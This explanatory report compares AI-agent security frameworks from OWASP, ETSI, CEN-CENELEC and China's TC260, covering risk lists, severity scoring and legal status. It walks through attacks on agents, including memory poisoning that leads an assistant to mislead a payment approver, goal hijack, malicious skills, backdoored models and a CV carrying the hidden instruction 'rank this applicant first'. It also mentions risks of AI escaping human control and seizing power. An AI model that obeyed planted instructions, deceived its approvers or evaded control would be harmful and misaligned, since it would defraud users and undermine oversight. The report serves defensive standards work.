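Least agency also has drawbacks. Every approval takes time, and people who approve dozens of actions a day may stop reading the requests. An agent can also mislead the approver. In Sotiropoulos's scenario for ASI09, an attacker corrupts an assistant's memory, which skews its check of a supplier payment against company policy. The assistant cites that check to tell a finance worker that the payment is safe, and the worker approves the payment, which is fraudulent. An approval step works better if it shows the person the raw facts, such as the new account number, as well as the agent's assessment.

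### Causes and effects in one list

That fraud fits two entries, ASI06 for the corrupted memory and ASI09 for the misplaced trust. The Auto-GPT attack began as a goal hijack and ended as unexpected code execution. TechRepublic describes a longer chain in which goal hijack leads to tool misuse, then cascading failures, and finally people trusting the result.

OWASP's categories often overlap because it doesn't sort risks by a single rule. Goal hijack describes what an attacker achieves, tool misuse what the agent then does, cascading failure how damage spreads, and trust exploitation a person's mistake. OWASP puts all of these in one list, while NIST keeps them apart by asking separate questions about each attack.

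This mostly helps developers, because each step is a chance to stop the attack. Someone who can't prevent the hijack may still be able to block the payment. But it makes incidents harder to count. One company might file EchoLeak under ASI01 because of how it began, and another under ASI02 because Copilot misused its ability to send mail. If reports of tool misuse then doubled, it would be hard to tell whether the attacks had changed or companies were just classifying them differently.

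### Where the model ends and the agent begins

OWASP published the 2026 edition of its older list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, on 3 August 2026. (LLM stands for large language model.) Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that it kept all ten categories from 2025 but reordered eight of them. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the new order:

| Risk | 2025 | 2026 |
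|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

Unbounded consumption, in which an attacker runs up someone else's computing bill, rose the most in the ranking. The largest drop was in improper output handling, which means that other software uses a model's output without checking it, for instance by running it as code.

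Excessive agency means that an application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it should. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, links its rise to the number of applications that can now update records and run workflows. Meiri, who works for the security company Akamai, also welcomes the broader scope of hidden context exposure. That category used to cover only the developer's instructions to the model. It now includes tool descriptions, user roles and permission rules, which an attacker can use to plan a more precise attack. Despite its broader scope, the category fell one place in the ranking.

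The agent list is meant to cover what the model list does not. According to Real Python, it deals with risks that have no equivalent in a single exchange with a model. That description fits forged messages between agents and cascading failures, which need several agents or several steps. It fits goal hijack less well, because goal hijack is largely prompt injection with the consequences included. Excessive agency is on the model list, even though least agency is the remedy for it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues explain that their project had already covered excessive agency but wanted to go deeper into agent security.

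Both lists also cover memory. Invicti warns that an injection written into persistent memory affects every later session that reads it, which is how ASI06 works. The lists therefore differ in emphasis. The model list mainly covers text going into and out of a model, while the agent list mainly covers what happens once the model starts acting, so a developer building Maria's assistant would need both.

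### Do more lists help?

OWASP released a longer catalogue, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, in February 2025, before the Top 10 for agents, and updated it to version 1.1 alongside the Top 10. Fidelis Security counts 17 threats in the catalogue, numbered T1 to T17, and describes the Top 10 as the "fast-access version". A team might start with the Top 10 and consult the catalogue for detailed threat modelling.

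OWASP also has a top 10 list of risks for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Flaws in MCP systems can be ordinary ones. For example, researchers found that many MCP servers accepted connections from anyone on the same local network.

The newest list, the Agentic Skills Top 10, reached version 1.0 on 17 August 2026. Its entries, AST01 to AST10, follow a skill from its author to its use on different platforms. They cover hostile skills, weak checks on where skills come from, excessive permissions, misleading descriptions, instructions fetched from outside, poor isolation, problems with updates, scanning and oversight, and the loss of security information when a skill moves between platforms. OWASP doesn't score the entries by severity, so AST01 isn't necessarily the most urgent.

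Skills are hard to secure because a malicious one need not contain any code. It can consist of plain English instructions to send a file to a certain address. It can also direct the agent to a web page that the author makes malicious only after a reviewer has checked it. In the ClawHavoc campaign, twelve accounts published 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, a public directory. At the campaign's peak, five of the directory's seven most downloaded skills were malware.

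Adversa AI, whose researchers reviewed the list before publication, got a malicious skill past all eight scanners it tried. The scanners it measured also flagged 9% to 62% of legitimate skills. A company that blocked every flagged skill would therefore lose many useful ones and still let some attacks through.

Adversa reads the skills list as a breakdown of ASI04, the supply chain category, which is cross-referenced in seven of the list's ten entries. This detail is a good reason to have the list, because the operator of a skill directory learns very little from the label "supply chain" but can act on an entry about skills that fetch outside instructions.

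The case is weaker when two lists cover the same risks. OWASP's scoring project, AIVSS, has its own ten "core risks" for agents, with different names and a different order from the ASI list. These two lists, the lists for models, MCP and skills, and the 17 threats in the catalogue contain 67 categories in total. An OWASP table matches each ASI entry to one main core risk and two others that overlap with it. The table is useful, but it would be unnecessary if the two projects had agreed on one list. A supplier who claims to cover "the OWASP Top 10" now has to specify which list they mean.

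### Scoring a vulnerability in an agent

AIVSS tries to supply the severity that the lists leave out. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to 19 March 2026, and OWASP plans version 1 for the end of the year. The method starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams already use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. It then adds an uplift for what an agent could do with the flaw:

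uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, which the assessor scores 0, 0.5 or 1 each. The factors are autonomy, tools, control through natural language, awareness of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changing identity, work with other agents, and self-modification. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 with weak or no protections, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

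In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw's CVSS score is only 2.1 because the attack takes skill and does little direct damage. The assistant's ten factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 4.98. With M at 1, the final score is 7.1, which moves the flaw from Low to just inside the High band, which starts at 7.0.

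Most of that score comes from the agent rather than the flaw, so OWASP advises reducing the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before working on a patch, which is an application of least agency.

However, the score's severity band depends on a debatable half-point. The example gives the assistant a full point for self-modification because it revises its own goals. The scoring guide reserves a full point for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or that generate and run code, and gives half a point to agents that can change only their own prompts or settings. Half a point seems more accurate here, and would lower the sum to 6.0 and the final score to 6.7, which is Medium. The change of band matters because OWASP tells users to ignore small differences within a band but act on differences between bands.

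The formula also gives all ten factors equal weight, so control through natural language adds as much to the score as the power to act without approval. Scores also cluster near the top of the scale. CVSS rates four of the ten worked examples Low or Medium, but AIVSS rates seven of them Critical and the other three High, partly because every example assumes weak or no protections. With strong protections, the shifting-goals example would drop to 4.7.

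OWASP's experts don't agree on which risk is worst. The agent Top 10 begins with goal hijack. AIVSS describes its core risks as listed in descending order of severity, and the equivalent risk, goal and instruction manipulation, is tenth. But when the AIVSS project surveyed its contributors in December 2025, they placed that risk among the top three, behind access control violations. The survey found only modest differences between the ten risks, whose average scores spanned 31% of the possible range.

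## ETSI and CEN-CENELEC: threats tied to the life cycle and to EU law

The European bodies begin with duties, whereas NIST and OWASP begin with threats. ETSI's standard EN 304 223 sets out what organisations should do at each stage of an AI system's life, and mentions threats mainly to explain why. CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard, prEN 18282, around five kinds of attack and weakness named in the EU's AI Act. Neither document has a chapter on agents. Both are voluntary, but following prEN 18282 could eventually give a company a legal advantage that ETSI's standard doesn't offer.

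### From a British code to a European Standard

EN 304 223 began as British policy. The UK government held a public consultation on a voluntary code of practice for AI cyber security, and ETSI based a technical specification, TS 104 223, on that code, according to a 2025 presentation by Scott Cadzow, chair of ETSI's Technical Committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence (TC SAI). *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the trade association techUK, names a second source, the guidelines for secure AI development from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA in the United States.

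ETSI published the specification in April 2025 and put it through the approval procedure for European Standards between 8 September and 8 December. It published the resulting standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), in December. The definition of end-users still refers to the British code as "the voluntary Code", without identifying it.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. The deadline did not apply to companies.

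### Thirteen principles and five roles

The standard has 13 principles, which ETSI divides into short numbered provisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported 72 provisions in the April specification, and the December standard has the same number.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as function; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | 26 |
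| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | 31 |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | 5 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 8 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 |

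Design and development account for 57 of the 72 provisions. Most attacks on agents happen after deployment, but a developer has to build most defences before release. The number of provisions per phase is therefore a poor guide to which attacks ETSI takes seriously.

ETSI assigns most duties to three roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, System Operators deploy and maintain it, and Data Custodians control who may use its data and keep that data accurate. The provisions mostly protect end-users and "affected entities", though one also requires end-users to protect sensitive data. Despite the name, ETSI defines affected entities as people and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems". This presumably means those affected by a system they don't use, such as the suppliers whom Maria's assistant pays.

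One organisation can have several roles. The company that sells Maria her assistant is a Developer, and probably also a System Operator if it runs the service. Maria is an End-user. But if she installed an open-source agent on the shop's computer and connected it to her inbox, she would arguably become the System Operator and take on that role's duties. A small shop would struggle to meet some of them, such as testing the system before using it.

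ETSI's drafting rules use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An organisation that claims to follow the standard has to meet the "shall" provisions but can depart from the "should" provisions. The standard uses "should" for independent security testers and for building in human oversight.

### How ETSI turns a threat into a requirement

ETSI names few threats. The introduction gives "data poisoning, model obfuscation, indirect prompt injection" and differences in data management as reasons why AI needs its own security rules. A provision on threat modelling lists "data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference". In model inversion, an attacker uses the model's answers to work out sensitive facts about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in that data. ETSI does not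 define model obfuscation or explain why it is a risk. It doesn't give the threats codes or rank them.

Data poisoning has no chapter of its own. Instead, it turns up in several provisions across the life cycle:

- Developers who train a model on public data must document where the data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. The record should include each web page's address and the time of collection. If someone later reports that a site was serving poisoned text, the developer can check whether the model learned from it.
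- Developers who let outsiders use a model through an API, a connection for other software, must apply controls against attacks that come that way. ETSI's example is a limit on the rate of requests, which makes it harder to poison a model quickly.
- System Operators should analyse their logs for changes in behaviour that poisoning might have caused.

An analyst would use NIST's taxonomy to assign this attack a code, while an engineer following ETSI's standard has to keep a record, set a limit and read a log.

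Provision 5.1.2-6 matters most for agents. When an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, Developers and System Operators must grant it only the permissions it needs to function and must assess the risks of those permissions. ETSI doesn't tie this requirement to any particular threat, so it helps against both outside attacks and the model's own mistakes, as NIST's least-privilege control does.

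Another provision, 5.1.3-2, requires Developers to tell System Operators about threats they can't remove, and System Operators to tell End-users. Prompt injection is an obvious candidate, since David C and others doubt that anyone can fully fix it. Maria's supplier should therefore tell her that a stranger's email might redirect her assistant, and what she can do about it.

However, indirect prompt injection appears only in the introduction and in none of the 72 provisions. A broader provision that would cover it requires Developers and System Operators to make systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". But ETSI doesn't specify how often attacks must succeed before a system fails this requirement. CAISI found that results depend heavily on which attacks a tester tries, so two honest testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same product. ETSI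 has a companion specification on assessing conformance, TS 104 216, to help with such judgments.

ETSI also lets System Operators weigh the cost of a control against their own tolerance for risk. This is realistic because some protections cost more than the loss they prevent, but it also means two companies could run the same agent with very different protections and both follow the standard.

### What ETSI has written about agents

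The word "agent" does not appear in EN 304 223. ETSI covers agents most fully in its *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, May 2025), a non-binding technical report that explains the provisions of TS 104 223 one by one. The guide defines agentic systems as "AI systems capable of initiating and executing actions autonomously", often by interacting with other systems, and borrows the term "excessive agency" from OWASP's list for language models.

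ETSI discusses agents in its guidance on permissions. It warns that an AI system's actions "are not fully predictable, and can be coerced by an attacker", which could lead to unauthorised access, stolen data and greater privileges for the attacker. The warning covers both hijacking and error. ETSI suggests that a team building a chatbot with access to other services ask what would happen if the chatbot used them in the wrong order or for the wrong purpose. The team might also list every connection and permission and ask a security specialist what harm the chatbot could do with them. ETSI also suggests that the provider of a language model that accepts plugins, such as a calendar app or an email service, test how the plugins work together.

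That last test is the most useful one for Maria's assistant, because a team that tested reading email and sending email separately could miss the theft of her invoices.

The guide works through four scenarios: a chatbot, a fraud detector, a commercial model provider and a small organisation with an open-access model. None of them is mainly about an agent. The guide's definition of prompt injection refers to harmful "outputs" rather than actions, so readers have to work out how it applies to actions such as bank transfers.

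ETSI leaves detailed classification to others. The guide lists a few common threats, including prompt injection, excessive agency and supply-chain attacks, and refers readers to OWASP's AI Exchange, MITRE ATLAS and NIST for complete taxonomies. These schemes are updated at different times. ETSI cites the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, even in the December 2025 standard, although NIST had published a new edition that March. The guide cites OWASP's list for language models without a date, which under ETSI's rules means the latest version. But it also refers to supply-chain vulnerabilities by the code LLM03, which reflects their third place on the list before OWASP moved them to fourth in August 2026.

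The guide is more helpful on severity. In one example, a company rates indirect prompt injection as high risk in a chatbot that helps with recruitment, but low risk in one that summarises internal documents. OWASP ranks prompt injection first for every kind of application, whereas ETSI expects each organisation to rank threats for itself. ETSI's approach suits the individual product better but makes it hard to compare two companies' ratings.

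TC SAI does not appear to have its own work item on threats to agents. In June 2026, ETSI's *TC SAI* page listed four recent documents: one on AI computing platforms, two on reporting incidents and one on harm from generative AI. ETSI had announced in January that a further report, TR 104 159, would apply the standard's principles to generative AI, with a focus on deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright, which are mostly problems with a model's output rather than an agent's actions.

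The committee may think its existing standard is enough to build on. For its security conference in October, ETSI (2026) scheduled a talk by Cadzow called "EN 304 223 — setting the baseline for addressing agentic AI". The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has started a technical report on how to evaluate the security of agents. It notified ETSI in December 2025, and TC SAI replied in March 2026.

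Other parts of ETSI are doing work on agents that does not classify threats. Flaherty's *ETSI forms group for AI agents* describes a committee on data sharing, which ETSI set up partly because agents make the flow of data between organisations more complex. The AI Standards Hub lists an ETSI study on using agents for network slicing (dividing one telecoms network into several virtual ones).

### Five terms in Article 15(5)

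Article 15(5) of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains a short list of threats. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. A system is high-risk mainly because of its use, for example in recruitment, credit scoring or medical devices. Where appropriate, its provider must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples (model evasion), confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

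The Act explains these terms in a few words at most. CEN and CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines them at greater length. Suppose a company uses an agent to read job applications, look up the applicants and draw up a shortlist.

| Term | Meaning in the draft | What could happen to the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An attacker manipulates the data that trains the model, or data it uses or retrieves later | Someone plants false records of past hires, and the model learns to favour one agency's candidates |
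| Model poisoning | An attacker alters the model's parameters, its design, its training process or a pre-trained part | A downloaded model has a backdoor that approves any CV containing a rare phrase |
| Model evasion | An attacker changes the system's correct behaviour on certain inputs | An applicant crafts a CV that earns an undeserved high score |
| Confidentiality attack | An attacker extracts training data, model parameters, hidden instructions or similar information | A competitor questions the system until it reveals details of earlier applicants |
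| Model flaw | The model has an exploitable weakness in its design, configuration or implementation | The developer put too few limits on how the model responds to text in a CV |

Four of the five items in the list are attacks, while the fifth, model flaws, covers vulnerabilities that those attacks might exploit. CEN and CENELEC note that flaws exist independently of attacks, and the draft has separate clauses for identifying vulnerabilities and identifying threats. But it groups flaws with the four attacks when it sets out measures, because the Act does. A company that counted incidents by these five terms could therefore count the same event twice.

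ETSI's standard and the CEN-CENELEC draft both use the term "data poisoning", but the draft defines it more broadly. ETSI limits it to malicious data in training datasets, while CEN and CENELEC also include data that a system uses or retrieves while it is running. A false bank account number in Maria's supplier notes could therefore count as data poisoning under the draft but not under ETSI's standard.

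Article 15(5) doesn't name prompt injection. The closest item is model evasion, which the Act describes as inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake. A CV with the hidden instruction "rank this applicant first" seems to fit that description. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change that produces very different behaviour, such as a photo with a faint pattern that fools an image classifier. The CV fits this definition less well, because the hidden instruction works through its meaning.

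CEN and CENELEC define direct and indirect prompt injection separately. In their draft, an injection is indirect when the instructions arrive through a source such as a document or web page instead of explicitly from the user at the time. NIST classifies injections by who the attacker is. The two approaches usually give the same result, but they can differ. Suppose a stranger posts a "useful prompt" online with a hostile line in it, and a user pastes it into their assistant. This points to indirect injection under NIST's scheme, because the attacker is a third party, but to direct injection under the draft, because the text reached the model explicitly from the user.

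### How the draft gives the list technical content

Article 15(5) gives providers little indication of how much protection is enough. CEN and CENELEC want prEN 18282 to supply "objective criteria" for deciding whether a particular measure works.

Under the draft, a provider first describes the system's purpose, surroundings and AI-related assets. It identifies vulnerabilities and threats, connects them, and decides which of the resulting risks are relevant. It then chooses measures, tests them and documents all this. For the recruitment agent, the provider might note that strangers write the CVs, that the model can't reliably separate a CV's content from instructions, and that a successful injection could deny someone a fair chance at a job. One measure might be to stop the model that reads CVs from changing the shortlist directly.

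For each of the five terms, the draft lists measures under five headings taken from the Act: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. "Control" here means limiting the consequences of an attack over time, which is narrower than its meaning elsewhere in security. The draft's general word for a protection is "measure".

The draft also has a clause on threats to generative AI, including language models. This clause has none of the five subheadings and starts on page 35, with the next clause starting on page 36. Data poisoning and model poisoning get about two pages each. No heading in the table of contents mentions agents, tools or memory. Page counts are only a rough measure of coverage, and some of the general measures would also help protect an agent. But the draft takes its structure from a law whose list of threats suits classifiers better than agents that send email and spend money.

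Much of an agent's security would fall outside the draft. CEN and CENELEC cover only risks specific to AI and leave conventional cybersecurity problems, such as a stolen password for the recruitment agent's email account, to other standards. The draft also defines cybersecurity in terms of malicious third parties, so an agent that deletes job applications by mistake would not clearly count as a security problem, although other parts of the AI Act, such as the rules on human oversight, might apply. CAISI, by contrast, included uncompromised models in its questions about agent security.

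If a technique isn't reasonably attainable for a provider's kind of system, the provider can use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. CEN and CENELEC also acknowledge that no measures can eliminate every risk.

### Status of the draft

prEN 18282 is still a draft, which the letters "pr" indicate. National standards bodies list it under the same title as CEN and CENELEC do. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German entry, dates the start of work to 2 October 2024. ISS's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the Serbian entry, gives 7 May to 6 July 2026 for the enquiry, when national members and others could comment on the draft. A catalogue entry for CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* shows that the draft reached this stage more than eight months late. The same entry gives a publication date of 12 January 2027 and marks the document "Not Harmonized".

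A European Standard normally needs a formal vote after the enquiry. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced a temporary exception for AI standards, to speed up work that companies need for the AI Act. If the enquiry goes well, the standard can be published without a vote, and the committee will deal with comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes that route, anyone who used the enquiry to ask for a chapter on agents would have to wait for the second edition.

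### Why a European Standard is not always a harmonised one

A company that follows an ETSI European Standard on AI security does not automatically satisfy the EU's law on AI security. The term "European Standard" describes how the standards bodies adopted a document. Only a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal, gives a presumption of conformity with the law.

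CEN and CENELEC are writing prEN 18282 at the Commission's request, and an annex matches it to the AI Act requirements it is meant to cover. ETSI can also produce harmonised standards, but its EN 304 223 has no such annex. The standard mentions the Act mainly to explain that a Developer can be a "provider" under the Act and a System Operator a "deployer". Estonia's national entry for EN 304 223, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations.

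Suppose two companies sell AI agents for recruitment. One follows EN 304 223, and the other follows prEN 18282 after its publication and citation. A regulator would presume that the second company meets the parts of Article 15 that the standard covers. The first company could submit its ETSI records as evidence, but it would have to show how they satisfy the Act. The presumption would not cover the Act's other requirements, and a regulator could challenge it with evidence that the product was insecure.

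ETSI's work could also play an indirect role in EU law. Mueck (2024) describes ETSI experts joining the working groups of the joint CEN-CENELEC committee and recommending ETSI documents for it to cite. The Commission discusses progress with all three standards bodies about once a month, according to Mueck and Licciardi (2025). In May 2025, ETSI published an analysis comparing the Act's needs with ETSI's work plan (ETSI, 2025).

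### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15, were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and a year later for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Under that schedule, the first group of providers would have had to comply less than four weeks after the enquiry on prEN 18282 closed and about five months before the standard's planned publication.

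The Commission proposed a package of amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that would delay the high-risk duties. In December 2025, the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* described the package as a mix of simpler rules, more testing in real conditions and centralised oversight. ETUC did not expect it to affect the standards work much. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

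If CEN and CENELEC publish the standard in January 2027, providers of recruitment systems will have almost eleven months to apply it before their duties begin. The Commission must also cite the standard in that time for the presumption to take effect before then. Until December 2027, a company that sells a recruitment agent in the EU has no duty under Article 15 to protect the agent against any of the five threats, though other laws may require such protection.

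### Does EU law cover agents?

An agent easily meets the AI Act's definition of an AI system, which covers machine-based systems with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. It is harder to tell whether a particular agent is high-risk, which under the Act depends mainly on its purpose rather than its autonomy. A simple program that scores CVs can be high-risk, while Maria's assistant probably isn't, even though it can empty her bank account.

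This approach fits general-purpose agents poorly because their owners can give them new jobs with a sentence. If Maria asked her assistant to rank applicants for a job in the shop, she would be using it for a high-risk purpose that its supplier may never have intended. Under Article 25 of the Act, someone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can become its provider, with a provider's duties. Maria is unlikely to know this, and the software might not change in any way that would alert her. CEN and CENELEC say that their standard can also apply to systems that aren't high-risk, but using it for those systems would be voluntary.

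On 12 February 2026, before the high-risk rules applied, the Dutch data protection authority warned against OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and similar systems. PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open-source AI agents as a Trojan horse for hackers* (2026) reports that users give OpenClaw full access to their computer and programs, including email, files and online services. The authority named data breaches, account takeovers and unauthorised remote access as major risks. It advised users and companies to keep such agents off sensitive systems, according to MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026).

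The authority enforces data protection law, which applies to personal data whatever kind of software handles it. It could therefore issue a warning without first deciding whether OpenClaw was high-risk. The AI Act would have been a weaker basis because of the delay and because it exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its rules on banned practices or transparency.

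The authority's three risks also differ from the five terms in Article 15(5) because they describe what happens to the agent's owner rather than to the model. If a hijacked agent leaked its owner's emails, the draft standard's term "model input theft" might fit, since the agent had read the emails as input. An attack that used the agent to take over an online account would be harder to classify.

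ETSI's provision on permissions comes closer to addressing the Dutch complaint. Few tasks require full access to a computer, so an organisation that followed EN 304 223 would have to restrict OpenClaw before using it. If a business runs the agent on its own machines, much of that duty would fall on the business as System Operator, even if the software was insecure when it arrived.

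## TC260: families and grades of AI risk

TC260's main document on AI, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, groups risks by where they come from: flaws in the technology, the ways people use it, and its wider effects on society. The framework is voluntary and covers all AI, not just agents. TC260 is drafting a national standard based on the framework's method for grading risks. The committee also administers GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended standard with numerical pass marks for chatbots and other generative AI services.

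### Three versions in two years

TC260 has released a new version of the framework every September, during China's national cybersecurity week.

| Version | Released | Families of risk | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Inherent and application | Recommends grading AI systems but names no levels |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Adds derivative risks | Three factors and five levels |
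| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Keeps all three | Grading principles in an appendix |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks, 13 in each family. Six of the inherent risks concern models and algorithms, including hallucination, theft of a model's parameters, and adversarial attacks. Four concern data, including poisoned training data and leaks. The other three concern the systems around the model: exploitable flaws and backdoors, insecure computing infrastructure, and supply chains.

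TC260 divides application risks into risks to cyberspace, the real world, people's thinking, and ethics. They include deepfakes that get past facial recognition, employees who paste business secrets into a chatbot, AI-written phishing emails, help with making weapons, "cognitive warfare" through fake news, and AI that escapes human control.

The third family, new in version 2.0, covers the effects of using AI on a large scale. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* gives the examples of job losses, pressure on energy and other resources, amplified bias, and threats to education and innovation. The family is partly a regrouping, because in 2024 TC260 had already listed discrimination and changes to employment as ethical risks of applying AI. Sheehan and Singer count nearly 30 risks in version 2.0, only a few more than in the first version.

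Because TC260 sorts risks by origin, a single attack can fall into two families. If a stranger uses an email to trick Maria's assistant into paying a false invoice, the attack exploits an inherent weakness of the model, but TC260 lists harm to property from "external attacks" as an application risk. The application family also includes criminals' use of AI to attack other people, which CAISI left out of its questions about agent security.

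### How TC260 pairs risks with countermeasures

Version 1.0 ends with a table that matches each of the 26 risks to one or more technical countermeasures, and each group of risks to broader policies. The two measures for data leaks, for example, are strict selection of training data and compliance with data protection rules when that data contains personal information.

Many of the risks in the table are paired with only general advice. For five of the six risks to models and algorithms, including bias, theft and adversarial attack, the table lists the same advice, to adopt secure development standards, which is too general to help an engineer much with any one of them.

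The entry in Version 1.0 that matters most for payments covers harm to people's safety and property when AI makes mistakes, loses control or comes under attack. Oddly, the table matches it only to better tracing of how customers use AI systems, which TC260 recommends to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction. A more useful measure, listed directly above tracing in the text, is to remove features that people might abuse and keep a system within a preset scope. This is close to OWASP's "least agency", but the table applies it to crime and weapons, not to accidents or attacks on the user.

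Pairing risks with countermeasures is still central to version 2.0, according to Sheehan and Singer. In one example they quote, TC260 warns that defects in an open-source model can spread to every product developers build on it, and that criminals can more easily train malicious models of their own. TC260 proposes stronger assessment of how such flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Assessment might reveal an inherited defect, but it would not stop a criminal who downloads a model and retrains it in private.

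TC260 also warns that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through AI systems that retrieve documents. One countermeasure, which TC260 had already recommended in 2024, is to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data. This would not stop a system from retrieving the material after training, which is the route TC260 describes.

For loss of control, TC260 suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and recommends that people keep the final say at critical stages. This is more specific than its 2024 advice on the same risk, when it called only for emergency controls in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure.

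### Agents, tools and supply chains

No entry in version 1.0 is specifically about agents. The closest is the last of the ethical risks, in which a future AI system acquires outside resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. A hijacked email assistant would instead fall under adversarial attack or harm to property.

Version 2.0 has more practical advice for people who build and run agents. TC260 reorganised its safety guidelines by stage of a system's life, having grouped them in 2024 by audience, such as developers or service providers. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 measures across research, deployment, operation and use. They include the ability to roll back a model, checking third-party tools for vulnerabilities at deployment, and keeping logs during operation.

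The tool check would help if Maria's calendar tool had a known flaw when she installed it. If its author added hostile code in a later update, a check made only at deployment would miss it, and she would have to rely on the logs or on another check.

TC260 and OWASP use the term "supply chain" differently, so matching their schemes by heading would pair two different risks. In version 1.0, TC260 defines the risk as foreign governments using export restrictions and other "unilateral coercive measures" to cut off chips, software and tools. OWASP's ASI04 concerns components that are delivered but turn out to be malicious. TC260 covers that problem under other headings. One entry deals with flaws and backdoors in toolkits and interfaces, and another with defects that pass from a base model to products built on it.

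Agents became much more prominent in September 2026 with TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. Its preface describes AI as moving from "answering questions" to "performing tasks" and notes agents' growing ability to plan, call tools and work across applications. It also warns that AI may speed up its own development beyond what people can foresee or control. An appendix setting out a framework for managing the risks of agents takes up nine pages in the Chinese text, compared with about eleven for the entire classification of risks.

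TC260 drafted version 3.0 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology centre that belongs to the regulator were among the organisations that took part, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a reprint of the official announcement. The announcement says that the new version updates the risk categories and adjusts the countermeasures but keeps the overall logic.

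### Three factors and five levels

The families don't indicate which risks are serious, so version 2.0 introduced a method for grading them based on how intelligent the system is, where people use it, and on what scale. Each risk is assigned one of five levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

TC260's factors describe the application as a whole, whereas OWASP's scoring system, AIVSS, rates one flaw at a time. Under TC260, two companies could use the same model with the same weakness and get different grades because one uses it to sort holiday photos and the other to control a power station.

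Sheehan and Singer describe the system as "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". TC260 expects sector regulators to adapt it, since health and financial regulators worry about different things.

Maria's assistant shows how much the risk grade depends on the assessor. Suppose it pays invoices of up to €500 by itself and asks her to approve larger ones, and 200,000 other shops use the same product.

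The assistant's level of intelligence is hard to settle because it makes small payments on its own but only recommends large ones. An assessor could grade it by its most independent behaviour or by how it handles the payments that could do the most damage. The setting is also open to argument, because the supplier might describe the assistant as office software, while a bank might describe it as a payment service, which sounds riskier.

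Scale causes the biggest disagreement. Maria uses one copy of the assistant, and a bad day might cost her a few thousand euros. But an attacker could send the same hidden instruction to every shop. If every assistant made one fraudulent payment of €500, the total loss would be €100 million. Even after considering all three factors, an assessor who looked only at Maria's shop might choose "low" or "moderate", while one who looked at the whole product might choose "major".

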